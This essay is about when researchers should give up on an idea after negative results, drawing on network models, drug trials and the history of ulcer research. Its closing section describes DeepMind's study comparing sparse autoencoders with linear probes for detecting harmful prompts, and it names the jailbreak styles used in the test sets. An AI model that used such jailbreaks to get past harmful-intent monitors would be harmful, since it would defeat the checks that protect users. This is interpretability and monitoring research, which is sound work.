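A simple example shows how large this trade-off can be. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time. Researchers try it ten times and drop it if it works fewer than five times. The chance that they drop it is

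$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{10-k}=0.166$$

If the whole field relies on this one test, there is a 17% chance that everyone abandons a good method. If four groups each run their own test and ignore the others' results, the chance that all four drop the method is $0.166^4$, or about 0.08%.

Now suppose the method works only 40% of the time, so the field should drop it. It would still pass a single test of ten attempts 37% of the time. If four groups test it separately, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them continues with it. Separate testing nearly eliminates the risk that the whole field drops a good method, but it makes it very likely that some group continues with a bad one.

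The four groups make 40 attempts between them, so it is fairer to judge them on all 40 results together. If they finish their tests, pool the results, and drop the method when it works fewer than 20 times, they make both errors less often than a field that relies on one test.

| How the field decides | Everyone drops a method that works 60% of the time | Someone keeps a method that works 40% of the time |
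|---|---|---|
| One shared test of 10 attempts | 17% | 37% |
| Four groups, each judging only its own 10 attempts | 0.08% | 84% |
| Four groups that pool 40 attempts before deciding | 7% | 13% |

The damage comes from the other three groups never starting after the first publishes a poor score, not from sharing results. The field then has ten attempts to judge by instead of 40, and the estimate stays wrong because nobody is collecting more. Clot removal for stroke avoided this because the successful trials were already enrolling patients when the negative ones came out. When few groups are testing an idea, other studies are less likely to be under way when a negative result appears, and Radomski and colleagues found almost nobody testing the bacterial theory.

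Pooling costs four times as much as a single test, which may be too much for an expensive trial of an unpromising drug. It also helps less if all the groups make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they all use a flawed version in which a sound idea succeeds only 40% of the time. Then the chance that four groups judging separately all drop a sound idea rises from 0.08% to about 8%.

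The search for ulcer bacteria shows how several laboratories could make the same mistake. In 1982 Warren and Marshall began trying to grow the bacteria from 100 patients' biopsies, and nothing grew from the first 34. The laboratory's technicians were discarding apparently empty plates after 48 hours, as they did with routine samples. Then some plates sat in the incubator for five days over the Easter holiday, and the bacteria appeared. If four hospitals had followed the same 48-hour rule, their four sets of negative results would have provided no more information than one set.

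### Zollman's model of a research community

In the example above, each group decides only once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled researchers who keep choosing, testing and talking to each other. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains his model with doctors who have two drugs for diabetes. The old drug is known to work for 50% of patients. The new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. The simulation runs as follows.

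1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better.
2. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they currently think is better.
3. Each doctor sees their own results and those of the doctors they are connected to.
4. Each doctor uses Bayes' rule to update their belief, and the next round begins.
5. The simulation ends when every doctor has chosen the old drug, or when all of them are almost certain that the new one is better.

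If the new drug helps $s$ out of $n$ patients, and its success rate is either $0.5+\varphi$ or $0.5-\varphi$, the update in step 4 multiplies a doctor's odds that the new drug is better by

$$\left(\frac{0.5+\varphi}{0.5-\varphi}\right)^{2s-n}$$

The odds therefore rise if the new drug helps more than half of the patients and fall if it helps fewer than half. Results for the old drug don't change anyone's belief about the new one. Once every doctor prefers the old drug, nobody collects more evidence on the new one, so the community keeps using the old one. This is the hot stove effect again, except that the doctors interpret all their evidence correctly.

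A difference of 0.1 percentage points is very hard to detect. Even though the new drug is better, it looks worse in 46% of batches of 1,000 patients. If six doctors all try it and pool their 6,000 results, there is still a 43% chance that it looks worse.

Zollman compared different patterns of communication. In a *complete network*, every doctor sees everyone's results, so a run of bad luck can lead them all to give up the new drug at once. In a *cycle*, the doctors form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results. The effect of bad luck then spreads slowly, and someone is more likely to keep using the new drug long enough for its advantage to show. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections were slower to agree but more often right.

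Zollman found that strong initial opinions have a similar effect, because stubborn doctors keep testing the new drug through a run of bad results. But if doctors are stubborn and also have few connections, they may never agree. Disagreement helps when it eventually ends, and Zollman calls this temporary disagreement *transient diversity*.

### When fewer connections help

Other philosophers took Zollman's result as possible advice for real scientists, so Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each one. They found that fewer connections between researchers help only when the problem is very difficult, meaning that the two options are nearly equal, there are few researchers, and each round produces little data.

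In a group of six, raising the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 51% shrank the advantage of the cycle to about 2 percentage points, and at 53% and above the advantage effectively disappeared. It shrank because misleading results became rarer. At 51%, a batch of 1,000 patients makes the better drug look worse about 25% of the time. At 53%, this happens less than 3% of the time, which is too rare to mislead a whole community for long.

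Larger groups also need isolation less. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 50.1%, the complete network reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100% of the time. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Very few communities would accept such a long delay to avoid a less than 1% chance of reaching the wrong answer.

These results make the model less relevant to the ulcer story than it first appears. In the settings where isolation helps most, choosing the wrong drug causes one extra failure per 1,000 patients. Antibiotics can cure most ulcers caused by *H. pylori*, while patients whose treatment only reduced acid tended to relapse. Researchers could easily have detected that difference by comparing the two treatments. Palmer's stain would also have misled anyone who repeated his study in the same way, however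 many patients they examined, so his result wasn't the kind of bad luck the model represents.

The ulcer case was the main historical example of too much communication leading scientists to drop a good theory, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that anyone will easily find a replacement. The model still shows that this is possible, but there is little evidence that it happens often.

Small changes to the researchers' behaviour can reverse Zollman's result. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. The cycle performs better when they do this 5% of the time, but the complete network performs better when they do it 35% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite a model in which some researchers are biased and try to persuade the rest. In that case, more connections help, presumably because honest results reach more people.

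A community can't easily tell which of these situations it is in, because the research is meant to find out how much the two ideas differ. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore recommend measures that help across many versions of the model. Having more researchers and collecting more data in each round both make it less likely that bad luck will decide the question. When neither is possible, they suggest that some researchers test the option that currently looks worse.

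Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a public good, because the person who tests an unpopular idea bears the burden while everyone benefits from the result. Researchers who look after their own careers will therefore explore too little. This is an argument for funders to pay for some of the work directly, particularly when only one or two groups are still working on an idea.

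In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared five factors that could stop a community from settling on a bad theory too soon: the number of connections, community size, the strength of initial beliefs, how researchers learn, and weak ties, which are occasional links between otherwise separate groups. They found that reducing connections is only one way to improve accuracy, and that gains in accuracy often require a lot of extra resources, so the most accurate community isn't always the best use of a research budget.

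Experiments suggest that the same trade-off applies to groups of real people. In several studies that Zollman reviews, groups searching for the best solution to a difficult problem sometimes did better when members could see less of each other's work, because they tried a wider range of solutions. But these were small groups working on artificial puzzles, and Zollman acknowledges that many of the models' predictions remain untested.

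### Scientists who keep two theories in mind

Zollman's doctors each hold a single opinion about which drug is better, but real scientists can favour one theory and still keep track of how well another would explain the evidence. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates scientists who do this, using two eighteenth-century theories of burning. In the first, burning objects release a substance called phlogiston and lose mass; in the second, they combine with oxygen and gain mass.

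In one experiment, all 24 simulated scientists first saw evidence that favoured phlogiston. The evidence then changed to favour oxygen, but only four of them could see it clearly. The other 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory only when their colleagues shared how strongly they favoured each theory. Hearing what each theory predicted wasn't enough to convince them by the end of the simulation.

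This is useful evidence about how a change of mind spreads, and a mistaken verdict could presumably spread the same way. But Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether a field benefits from keeping an unpopular theory alive, because both theories remain available throughout and the simulated scientists don't choose their experiments. Evidence on both theories keeps arriving whatever anyone believes, so neither can go untested as the new drug can in Zollman's model.

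### How to read a field's silence

People who return to an abandoned idea will usually hear that somebody would have made it work by now if it were right. When Warren told colleagues about the bacteria, they similarly asked why nobody had described them before, and the apparent lack of earlier reports became one of the main arguments against him. In fact, researchers had described stomach bacteria many times over the previous century, often in animals, and had usually treated them as a curiosity.

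A lack of new papers on an idea is good evidence against it only if researchers kept testing it and found no support. Suppose a researcher is 30% confident in an idea. If five groups independently test adequate versions of it, each with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and all get negative results, the researcher's confidence should fall to less than 0.02%. If one group gets a negative result and the other four leave the field after reading about it, confidence should fall only to about 8%. The two cases can look the same to outsiders because five groups have stopped publishing in both.

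People can make this mistake even when they reason perfectly well. Zollman illustrates it with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and then announces which colour they think is more common. Imagine you are fourth in line and have drawn two blue marbles and one red, but the first three people have all said "red". The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out or outweighs your own draw. The second person's answer adds a little more evidence for red. The third would probably have said "red" whatever they had drawn, so you learn almost nothing from their answer.

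You therefore say "red" too, and so does everyone after you. Economists call this an *information cascade*. A hundred people can give the same wrong answer based on only the first two draws. Experiments largely confirm that groups waste information this way, although some participants trust their own draw, which helps those who come after them. Researchers are in a similar position when they can see that other groups have left a field but can't see what results, if any, those groups had.

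A wish to fit in can make this worse. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added it to a version of Zollman's model. Suppose that a researcher has $a$ neighbours who use method A and $b$ who use method B, that $E_A$ is the success rate the researcher expects from method A, and that $k$ measures how much they care about conforming. The value they place on using method A is then

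$$u_A = k(a-b) + E_A$$

The value of method B has the same form, with $a$ and $b$ swapped. If a researcher expects B to succeed 5 percentage points more often than A, but all five of their neighbours use A, they will choose A if $k$ is above 0.005. They still believe B is better but produce no evidence for it. Weatherall and O'Connor found that pressure to conform generally made communities less likely to reach the right answer.

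Weatherall and O'Connor give the historical example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who made student doctors wash their hands at a Vienna maternity clinic in 1847. About 10% of the clinic's patients had been dying of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% at the midwives' clinic next door, and deaths fell sharply afterwards. Other doctors still rejected the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor admit that nobody can know how much of this rejection was due to conformity, since doctors were also offended by the idea that their hands were dirty and found his theory of the disease hard to believe.

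A researcher can often find out what it means that a field has stopped discussing an idea by counting tests instead of papers. The useful facts are how many groups collected their own data, whether their tests differed, and whether anyone has run a test since the method improved. Researchers who left the topic can often say whether they got negative results themselves or had only read about someone else's. In 1975, such a search on stomach ulcers would have found Palmer's study with the ordinary stain, several reports of bacteria that nobody had followed up, and hardly any attempts to treat ulcers with antibiotics.

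## When a negative result should end the work

Researchers gave up too soon on olaparib and the bacterial theory of ulcers, but many negative results are correct. In medicine, ignoring a correct one can kill patients.

### How often promising treatments fail

About half of the drugs that reach their final trials fail, although most of them looked promising beforehand. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. By the end of 2015, 344 of them (54%) had not won approval in any country. Of these, 195 didn't work well enough, 59 had safety problems, and 74 failed for commercial reasons such as bankruptcy. The researchers couldn't find the reason for the other 16.

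The odds are worse earlier in development. According to Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025), about a third of patients in phase 2 cancer trials received a treatment that advanced to phase 3, and one in six received one that was eventually approved.

The historical success rate for drugs in late-stage trials is close to 50%, which is a sensible starting point for interpreting a failed trial. If a trial has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, someone who was 50% confident that the drug worked should be about 10% confident after a negative result. A team that was 90% confident will still be at 49% and may well want another trial, but it needs a good explanation of why its drug was so much more likely to succeed than most.

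The failure rate can't show how often companies were wrong to give up, because a good drug dropped by mistake also counts as a failure.

Promising early results are a weak reason to continue after a larger, later trial fails. The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes treatments, including iniparib, that did well in phase 2. Phase 3 trials then failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. The FDA picked these examples from many candidates, so they don't give a failure rate, but they show how convincing a misleading early result can be.

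One of the 22 was a clotting drug, recombinant factor VIIa, for patients with bleeding in the brain. In a blinded, placebo-controlled trial of 399 patients, it reduced bleeding, deaths and disability. In the next trial, with nearly 850 patients, it reduced bleeding again, but about 20% of patients died whether they received it or not. Dangerous clots were also more common in patients who received the drug.

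Another was Pfizer's torcetrapib, which raises "good" cholesterol and lowers "bad" cholesterol by blocking an enzyme called CETP. It did both in a phase 3 trial of more than 15,000 people, but those who took it were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. They may not notice the extra beats, but people who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to suppress them with drugs. Two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, became very popular in the 1980s, and by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them for some kind of irregular heartbeat, according to manufacturers' estimates in Maloney's editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*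 (1989).

Doctors knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but not whether this saved lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. Its summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, explains that patients first tried the drugs openly, and the investigators then randomized into the main trial only those who tolerated a drug and whose extra beats fell by at least 80%.

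The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The death rate was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects, so the true harm may have been smaller, but even the low end of the interval is a 60% increase in deaths.

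This result justified an immediate change in practice. The patients had few or no symptoms, so the drugs offered them little except the hope of a longer life. Continuing the drugs would kill some patients if the trial was right, while stopping would only lose them a benefit nobody had demonstrated if it was wrong.

The safety board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989, and the warning was on the front page of the *New York Times* on 26 April. The full report appeared in August. Maloney describes the anger of doctors whose patients were calling about a study the doctors hadn't been able to read. He also reports the officials' argument that informing doctors separately would have taken several months and might have led to more deaths. The officials had the better argument, since the extra deaths in the study had occurred within ten months.

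The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, which had not shown a significant increase in deaths. This was defensible, because encainide and flecainide might have shared a danger unrelated to suppressing extra beats. But in the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. The investigators stopped that trial early too, when they calculated that it had less than an 8% chance of showing a survival benefit. The extra test made the case against the idea much stronger, but it also harmed patients.

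### What makes a negative result decisive

Vitamin E is another, less dramatic example of a strong negative result. In 1993, two large observational studies found that the risk of heart disease was 37% lower in men who took it (with an interval from 16% to 53% lower) and 41% lower in women who did (9% to 62%). But people who choose to take vitamins may be healthier in other ways. In 2000, a large randomized trial called HOPE found 5% more cardiovascular events with vitamin E, with an interval from 5% fewer to 16% more. The largest benefit compatible with HOPE (5%) was therefore smaller than the smallest benefit compatible with either observational study (9%).

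The table compares these two cases with SYMPLICITY HTN-3, the 2014 trial of renal denervation, which was negative but much less decisive.

| | Encainide and flecainide (CAST) | Vitamin E (HOPE) | Renal denervation (SYMPLICITY HTN-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effect within the interval | 60% more deaths | 5% fewer cardiovascular events | 6.9 mmHg lower blood pressure |
| Strong version, favourable conditions? | Yes, the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats | Mostly, with a high dose of natural vitamin E for over four years | Doubtful, since doctors may have destroyed too few nerves |
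| Endpoint that matters to patients? | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through the link between blood pressure and heart disease |
| Did other trials agree? | Yes, with a third drug | Yes, in many trials | Partly, since most later trials found a modest benefit |
| Clear harm? | Yes | Not in HOPE, but pooled trials found slightly more deaths | No |

A narrow confidence interval shows that one version of an idea doesn't help the patients who received it. A researcher can conclude that the whole idea is wrong only if they know that the version was strong and the conditions were favourable. For example, if suppressing extra heartbeats doesn't save patients whose extra beats respond well to the drugs, it is unlikely to save those whose beats respond poorly.

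The endpoint matters because a treatment can improve a laboratory measure without helping the patient. Encainide would have looked successful in a trial that measured only extra heartbeats, as would torcetrapib in one that measured only cholesterol. A treatment can also help patients without changing a measure that researchers wrongly thought important, so a negative result on that measure is a poor reason to stop.

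Repeating a trial independently protects against errors that a narrow confidence interval can't reveal, such as a mistake in preparing the drug. Repetition is less important when the first trial finds serious harm, because a second trial would expose more people to that harm. Clear harm can be enough on its own to end work on a treatment. If a trial finds no harm and only fails to show a benefit, its confidence interval has to exclude any benefit worth having before the work should end.

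### Claims that outlast the evidence

Large trials don't always persuade people to drop a claim. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research*, found that later research contradicted 16% of the highly cited claims that a treatment worked. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, studied what happens to such claims afterwards.

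By the end of 2006, the two 1993 vitamin E studies had 1,395 and 1,234 citations, and HOPE had 704. Tatsioni and colleagues sampled papers from three different years that cited either 1993 study, and judged whether each paper supported vitamin E for preventing heart disease.

| View of vitamin E | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 77% | 57% | 50% |
| Mixed | 21% | 29% | 16% |
| Unfavourable | 2% | 14% | 34% |

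Five years after HOPE, half of these papers still supported vitamin E. Papers that also cited HOPE were far less favourable than papers from 1997, while those that did not cite it were not significantly less favourable. Some authors who left HOPE out may not have known about it, and others may have preferred not to mention it.

The pattern was similar for beta-carotene, a nutrient that researchers had hoped would prevent cancer. Trials published between 1994 and 1996 found no benefit, and two of them found 18% and 28% more lung cancer. A decade later, 10 of 16 papers citing the main review in favour of beta-carotene still supported it, and nine of those ten cited none of the trials that contradicted it. Of 47 papers from 2006 that cited a well-known study of oestrogen for preventing dementia, 29 were favourable, although a large trial had failed to confirm the benefit in 2004. Support for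 oestrogen was easier to defend, because that trial's confidence interval, from 17% less dementia to 166% more, still allowed for a modest benefit.

These percentages exaggerate how many researchers still believed the claims. Papers that cite a study are more likely to agree with it, and Tatsioni and colleagues chose these papers partly to see how people defended the original claim. When they sampled 29 papers from 2005 that cited HOPE, only six favoured vitamin E. The original studies were also losing influence. By 2006, citations to the two vitamin E studies had fallen to 20% of their peak, while citations to all papers from the same journal and year had fallen to 55% of their 1997 level.

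Almost all the continued support came from specialist journals, often in papers that used the old claim to justify related laboratory work. A researcher checking whether a claim has survived a large trial should therefore be wary of asking only people whose work depends on it.

### Revising a claim after it fails

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to distinguish a reasonable defence of an idea from a stubborn one. He described science as a competition between research programmes, each with a *hard core* of central claims and a *protective belt* of other assumptions. It is normal for a programme's supporters to change these other assumptions when a prediction fails. A programme is *progressive* if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be correct. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain away known results.

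Astronomers have explained failed predictions by proposing an unseen planet, successfully for Uranus but not for Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, they kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 an observer found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

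Clot removal for stroke was progressive in this sense. Its supporters claimed it would work if doctors used better devices and treated only patients with a confirmed blockage, and five trials then found that it did.

Supporters of vitamin E defended it differently after the negative trials. Tatsioni and colleagues collected their arguments. Supporters suggested that the patients had the wrong genes, diet or lifestyle, or that their disease was too advanced. They also objected that some trials had used synthetic vitamin E, that patients might not have taken it with fatty food, and that it might need more than five years to work. Any one of these could be true, but together they could be used to dismiss almost any negative trial.

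Some of the arguments also fail when we check them. HOPE used natural vitamin E, so the complaint about the synthetic form doesn't apply to it. The 1993 studies reported a large benefit after only two years, which is hard to reconcile with a treatment that needs more than five to work. Extending the HOPE trial to about seven years still showed no benefit.

Paul Feyerabend objected to using Lakatos's distinction as advice because it has no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. Lakatos accepted that a scientist could rationally stay with such a programme, provided they were honest about its poor record, but he thought journals and funders could reasonably refuse to support it.

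The bacterial theory of ulcers supports Feyerabend's point, since a funder in 1975 could fairly have called the theory stagnant. But hardly anyone had been testing it, whereas vitamin E had repeatedly failed in large trials.

The distinction can still help someone decide whether to continue after a failure. They can ask what the revised claim predicts that the original didn't, and whether they have the resources to test that prediction. If the revision only explains why the last study didn't count, they have little reason to expect the next one to go better.

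### Ending a treatment without ending research

A negative result can end a treatment's clinical use and still leave good reasons to study it. Doctors need good evidence of benefit to give a treatment routinely, but researchers only need a question worth answering and a safe enough way to answer it.

After CAST, the FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to stop using encainide and flecainide for less serious irregular rhythms. They left the approval for immediately life-threatening rhythms in place, because CAST hadn't studied patients with those. The *Preliminary report* likewise concluded that nobody knew whether the results applied to other patients.

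Doctors still use flecainide, mainly for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers, in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) accepts CAST's findings but argues that doctors have applied them too widely. Most CAST patients had weakened hearts, and over a third of those on the drugs had received no treatment to restore blood flow. Guidelines nevertheless exclude many people with different heart conditions.

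The evidence for relaxing these limits is weak. In one comparison of patients with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of those on another class of drugs. But doctors chose who got which drug and may have given flecainide to healthier people. The same sort of problem made vitamin E look so good. In another study, patients with obstructed arteries did much worse on flecainide and related drugs than on another drug, sotalol. Karakasis and colleagues say the evidence isn't strong enough to change practice and call for new prospective studies. That seems right, but it would be reckless to run those studies in patients like the ones in CAST.

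Researchers also kept pursuing the wider goal of preventing sudden death after a heart attack. They had more success with implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a deadly rhythm when one starts. In a later trial of heart attack survivors with badly weakened hearts, patients with a defibrillator had a 31% lower death rate than those who received only conventional treatment.

Research on CETP also continued after torcetrapib. Torcetrapib had raised patients' blood pressure, so it was reasonable to suspect that the drug itself was at fault and that blocking CETP was safe. Companies have since tested at least four more CETP drugs in large trials. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib had no benefit. Anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by only 9%, and Merck decided not to seek approval for it. Obicetrapib lowered "bad" cholesterol in a trial of about 2,500 patients, but torcetrapib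 had done that too, so only a trial that measures heart attacks and deaths can show whether it helps. Continuing was a fair decision, but it cost a great deal, and the first three of these four drugs never reached the market.

When a company ends its research on a drug, other researchers need to see the results to judge whether the drug should have been abandoned. Hwang and colleagues found published results of the main trials for only 40% of the failed drugs, and for only 8% of those that failed for commercial reasons.

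### How often abandoned ideas later succeed

Researchers have counted drug failures carefully, but the number of abandoned ideas that later succeed is much harder to estimate. Cambridge Judge Business School reports a partial figure from a study of 834 new molecules that entered clinical trials. Fewer than 2%, or at most 16, eventually reached the market in a different area of medicine from the one in which companies first tested them.

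This suggests that finding a new use for a failed drug is rare, but it leaves out other kinds of revival. Olaparib wouldn't count, because it returned as a treatment for the same cancer. A successful new drug based on an old idea wouldn't count either, because it is a different molecule.

Individual success stories can also mislead. Yandell's *Lazarus Drugs* describes the antibiotic oritavancin, which the FDA approved about 20 years after Eli Lilly began developing it. Lilly dropped the drug in 2001 when the company closed its whole antibiotic programme, so the later approval isn't an example of a drug recovering from a mistaken negative result.

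Even an accurate count of revived drugs would be hard to interpret. If only 2% of abandoned drugs ever succeeded, companies might be right to drop nearly all of them, or they might seldom re-examine them.

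## The negative results on sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a language model, are the subject of one of the clearest recent cases in AI safety of researchers cutting back after negative results. A team at Google DeepMind had invested heavily in them. In 2025 the team found that the autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method on a practical task, and lowered the priority of further research on them.

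### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model converts each word or part of a word it reads into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it revises layer by layer. Activations carry information about the text, such as whether it is in French or describes a crime, but researchers have struggled to find a separate number for each concept.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept gets its own direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list. The patterns overlap, but only a few concepts are relevant to any one word, so the overlap does little harm. If the hypothesis is right, an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum

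$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_j a_j\mathbf{f}_j$$

where $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly that concept is present, which is usually zero.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to recover these directions. Its encoder expands the activation into a much longer list, $\mathbf{z}$, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activation as closely as it can, using one learned direction for each entry. In a typical setup from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the model's activations have 2,304 numbers and the SAE expands them to 73,728, of which about 160 are active at a time. If the rebuilt activation is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, standard training minimises

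$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using too many entries, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Each entry is called a *latent*. Researchers train the SAE without specifying which concepts it should represent, then work out what a latent represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

A *linear probe* is much simpler. Researchers label examples of, say, harmful and harmless requests and record the model's activations for each one. They then fit one weight for each number in the activation. The probe flags harmful requests the way a simple perceptron would, except that its inputs come from inside another model.

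A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what people already know to look for. SAEs need no labels, which is why safety researchers were excited about them. In the most ambitious plan, *enumerative safety*, researchers would list everything a model represents and check the list for dangerous items, such as an intention to deceive its users. Others had more modest hopes, such as a quick way to find out why a model had behaved strangely.

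### DeepMind's test

Nobody has a list of the concepts a real model uses, so there is nothing to check an SAE's latents against, and latents can look meaningful without being those concepts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already do something useful that existing methods couldn't easily do.

They chose to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts with a *jailbreak*, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. A harmful request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. To make detection harder, they also put harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in that text. They then tested each method on a second set of prompts that came from different sources and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

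| | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only seem toxic, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role play, a "cocky genius" character, a string of text optimised to defeat safeguards | "Evil confidant", a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Innocent tasks | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
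| Number of examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The team read activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected ordinary linear probes to do better on familiar prompts, since a probe learns directly from the labels, but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A *sparse probe*, which uses only a few SAE latents, might have to rely on the concepts that matter.

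The linear probe generalized better than the probes that used sparse autoencoder latents. Smith and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used only the best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes with somewhere between 5 and 20 latents scored almost perfectly on familiar prompts but lower on unfamiliar ones.

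The team then checked whether they had used a poor version of the method. They had trained their SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on real chats, so the SAEs might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversation. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Neither training new SAEs from scratch on chats nor several other variations did better than fine-tuning.

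In another experiment, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. Scores fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar prompts they fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts, and fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of it.

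SAEs did prove useful for finding errors in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They also found formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the main comparison, in which the linear probe beat the SAEs. Without this cleaning, the probe would probably have learned the same accidental patterns and done worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAEs may have contributed to its near-perfect score.

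The baseline's score of 0.999 also limits the comparison, because even an ideal SAE could only tie with it. Smith and colleagues would have counted a near tie as encouraging if the SAE worked in a different way, but this task couldn't have revealed an advantage that SAEs might have on harder problems.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues decided to put fundamental SAE research aside "for the moment" and explore other topics, such as comparing the insides of two models and studying models trained to deceive. They kept SAEs as a tool but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

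The team based this decision on more than its own experiment, whose results it called "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model and at steering its behaviour. SAEs also had known defects. For instance, a latent for a general concept sometimes fails to respond to particular examples of it because a more specific latent responds instead. The few successes against proper baselines were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

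They also said they might return to the work if there were an important and tractable new research question or significant progress on the core problems. This is a reopening condition, but a vague one. Naming a score on a particular task would have made it much easier to tell when the condition was met.

### Marks and Nanda on what the test measured

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued about the result on X with Samuel Marks, who researches interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Anthropic. Marks copied the exchange to the forum where the team had published the result. Nanda thought the experiment tested whether SAEs break activations down completely into clear concepts. If they did, he said, they should have worked better.

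Marks disagreed. He thought the experiment tested a different claim, that a classifier generalises better when it depends on a small number of sensible concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect that to be true. Even if an SAE perfectly captured every concept in the model, a probe that used only a few of its latents might still generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe.

He also thought the team had drawn too narrow a lesson. Someone who uses a linear probe only to classify prompts, and never looks at the direction it learned, isn't doing interpretability. When such a probe outperforms SAEs, it suggests that the task requires interpretability less than people thought. Marks accepted that some evidence, such as poor reconstructions, counted against SAEs specifically, but he thought a simple classifier's success should lower confidence in the whole field.

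Nanda's best reply was that the SAEs had lost by a wide margin. He would have been happy with a narrow loss, but he argued that a large gap means the SAEs failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because SAEs are bad at finding it. Either explanation is a problem for someone who wants to use SAEs to detect harmful intent. He repeated that he had changed his mind because of many results together, and he agreed that the team could have chosen better tasks.

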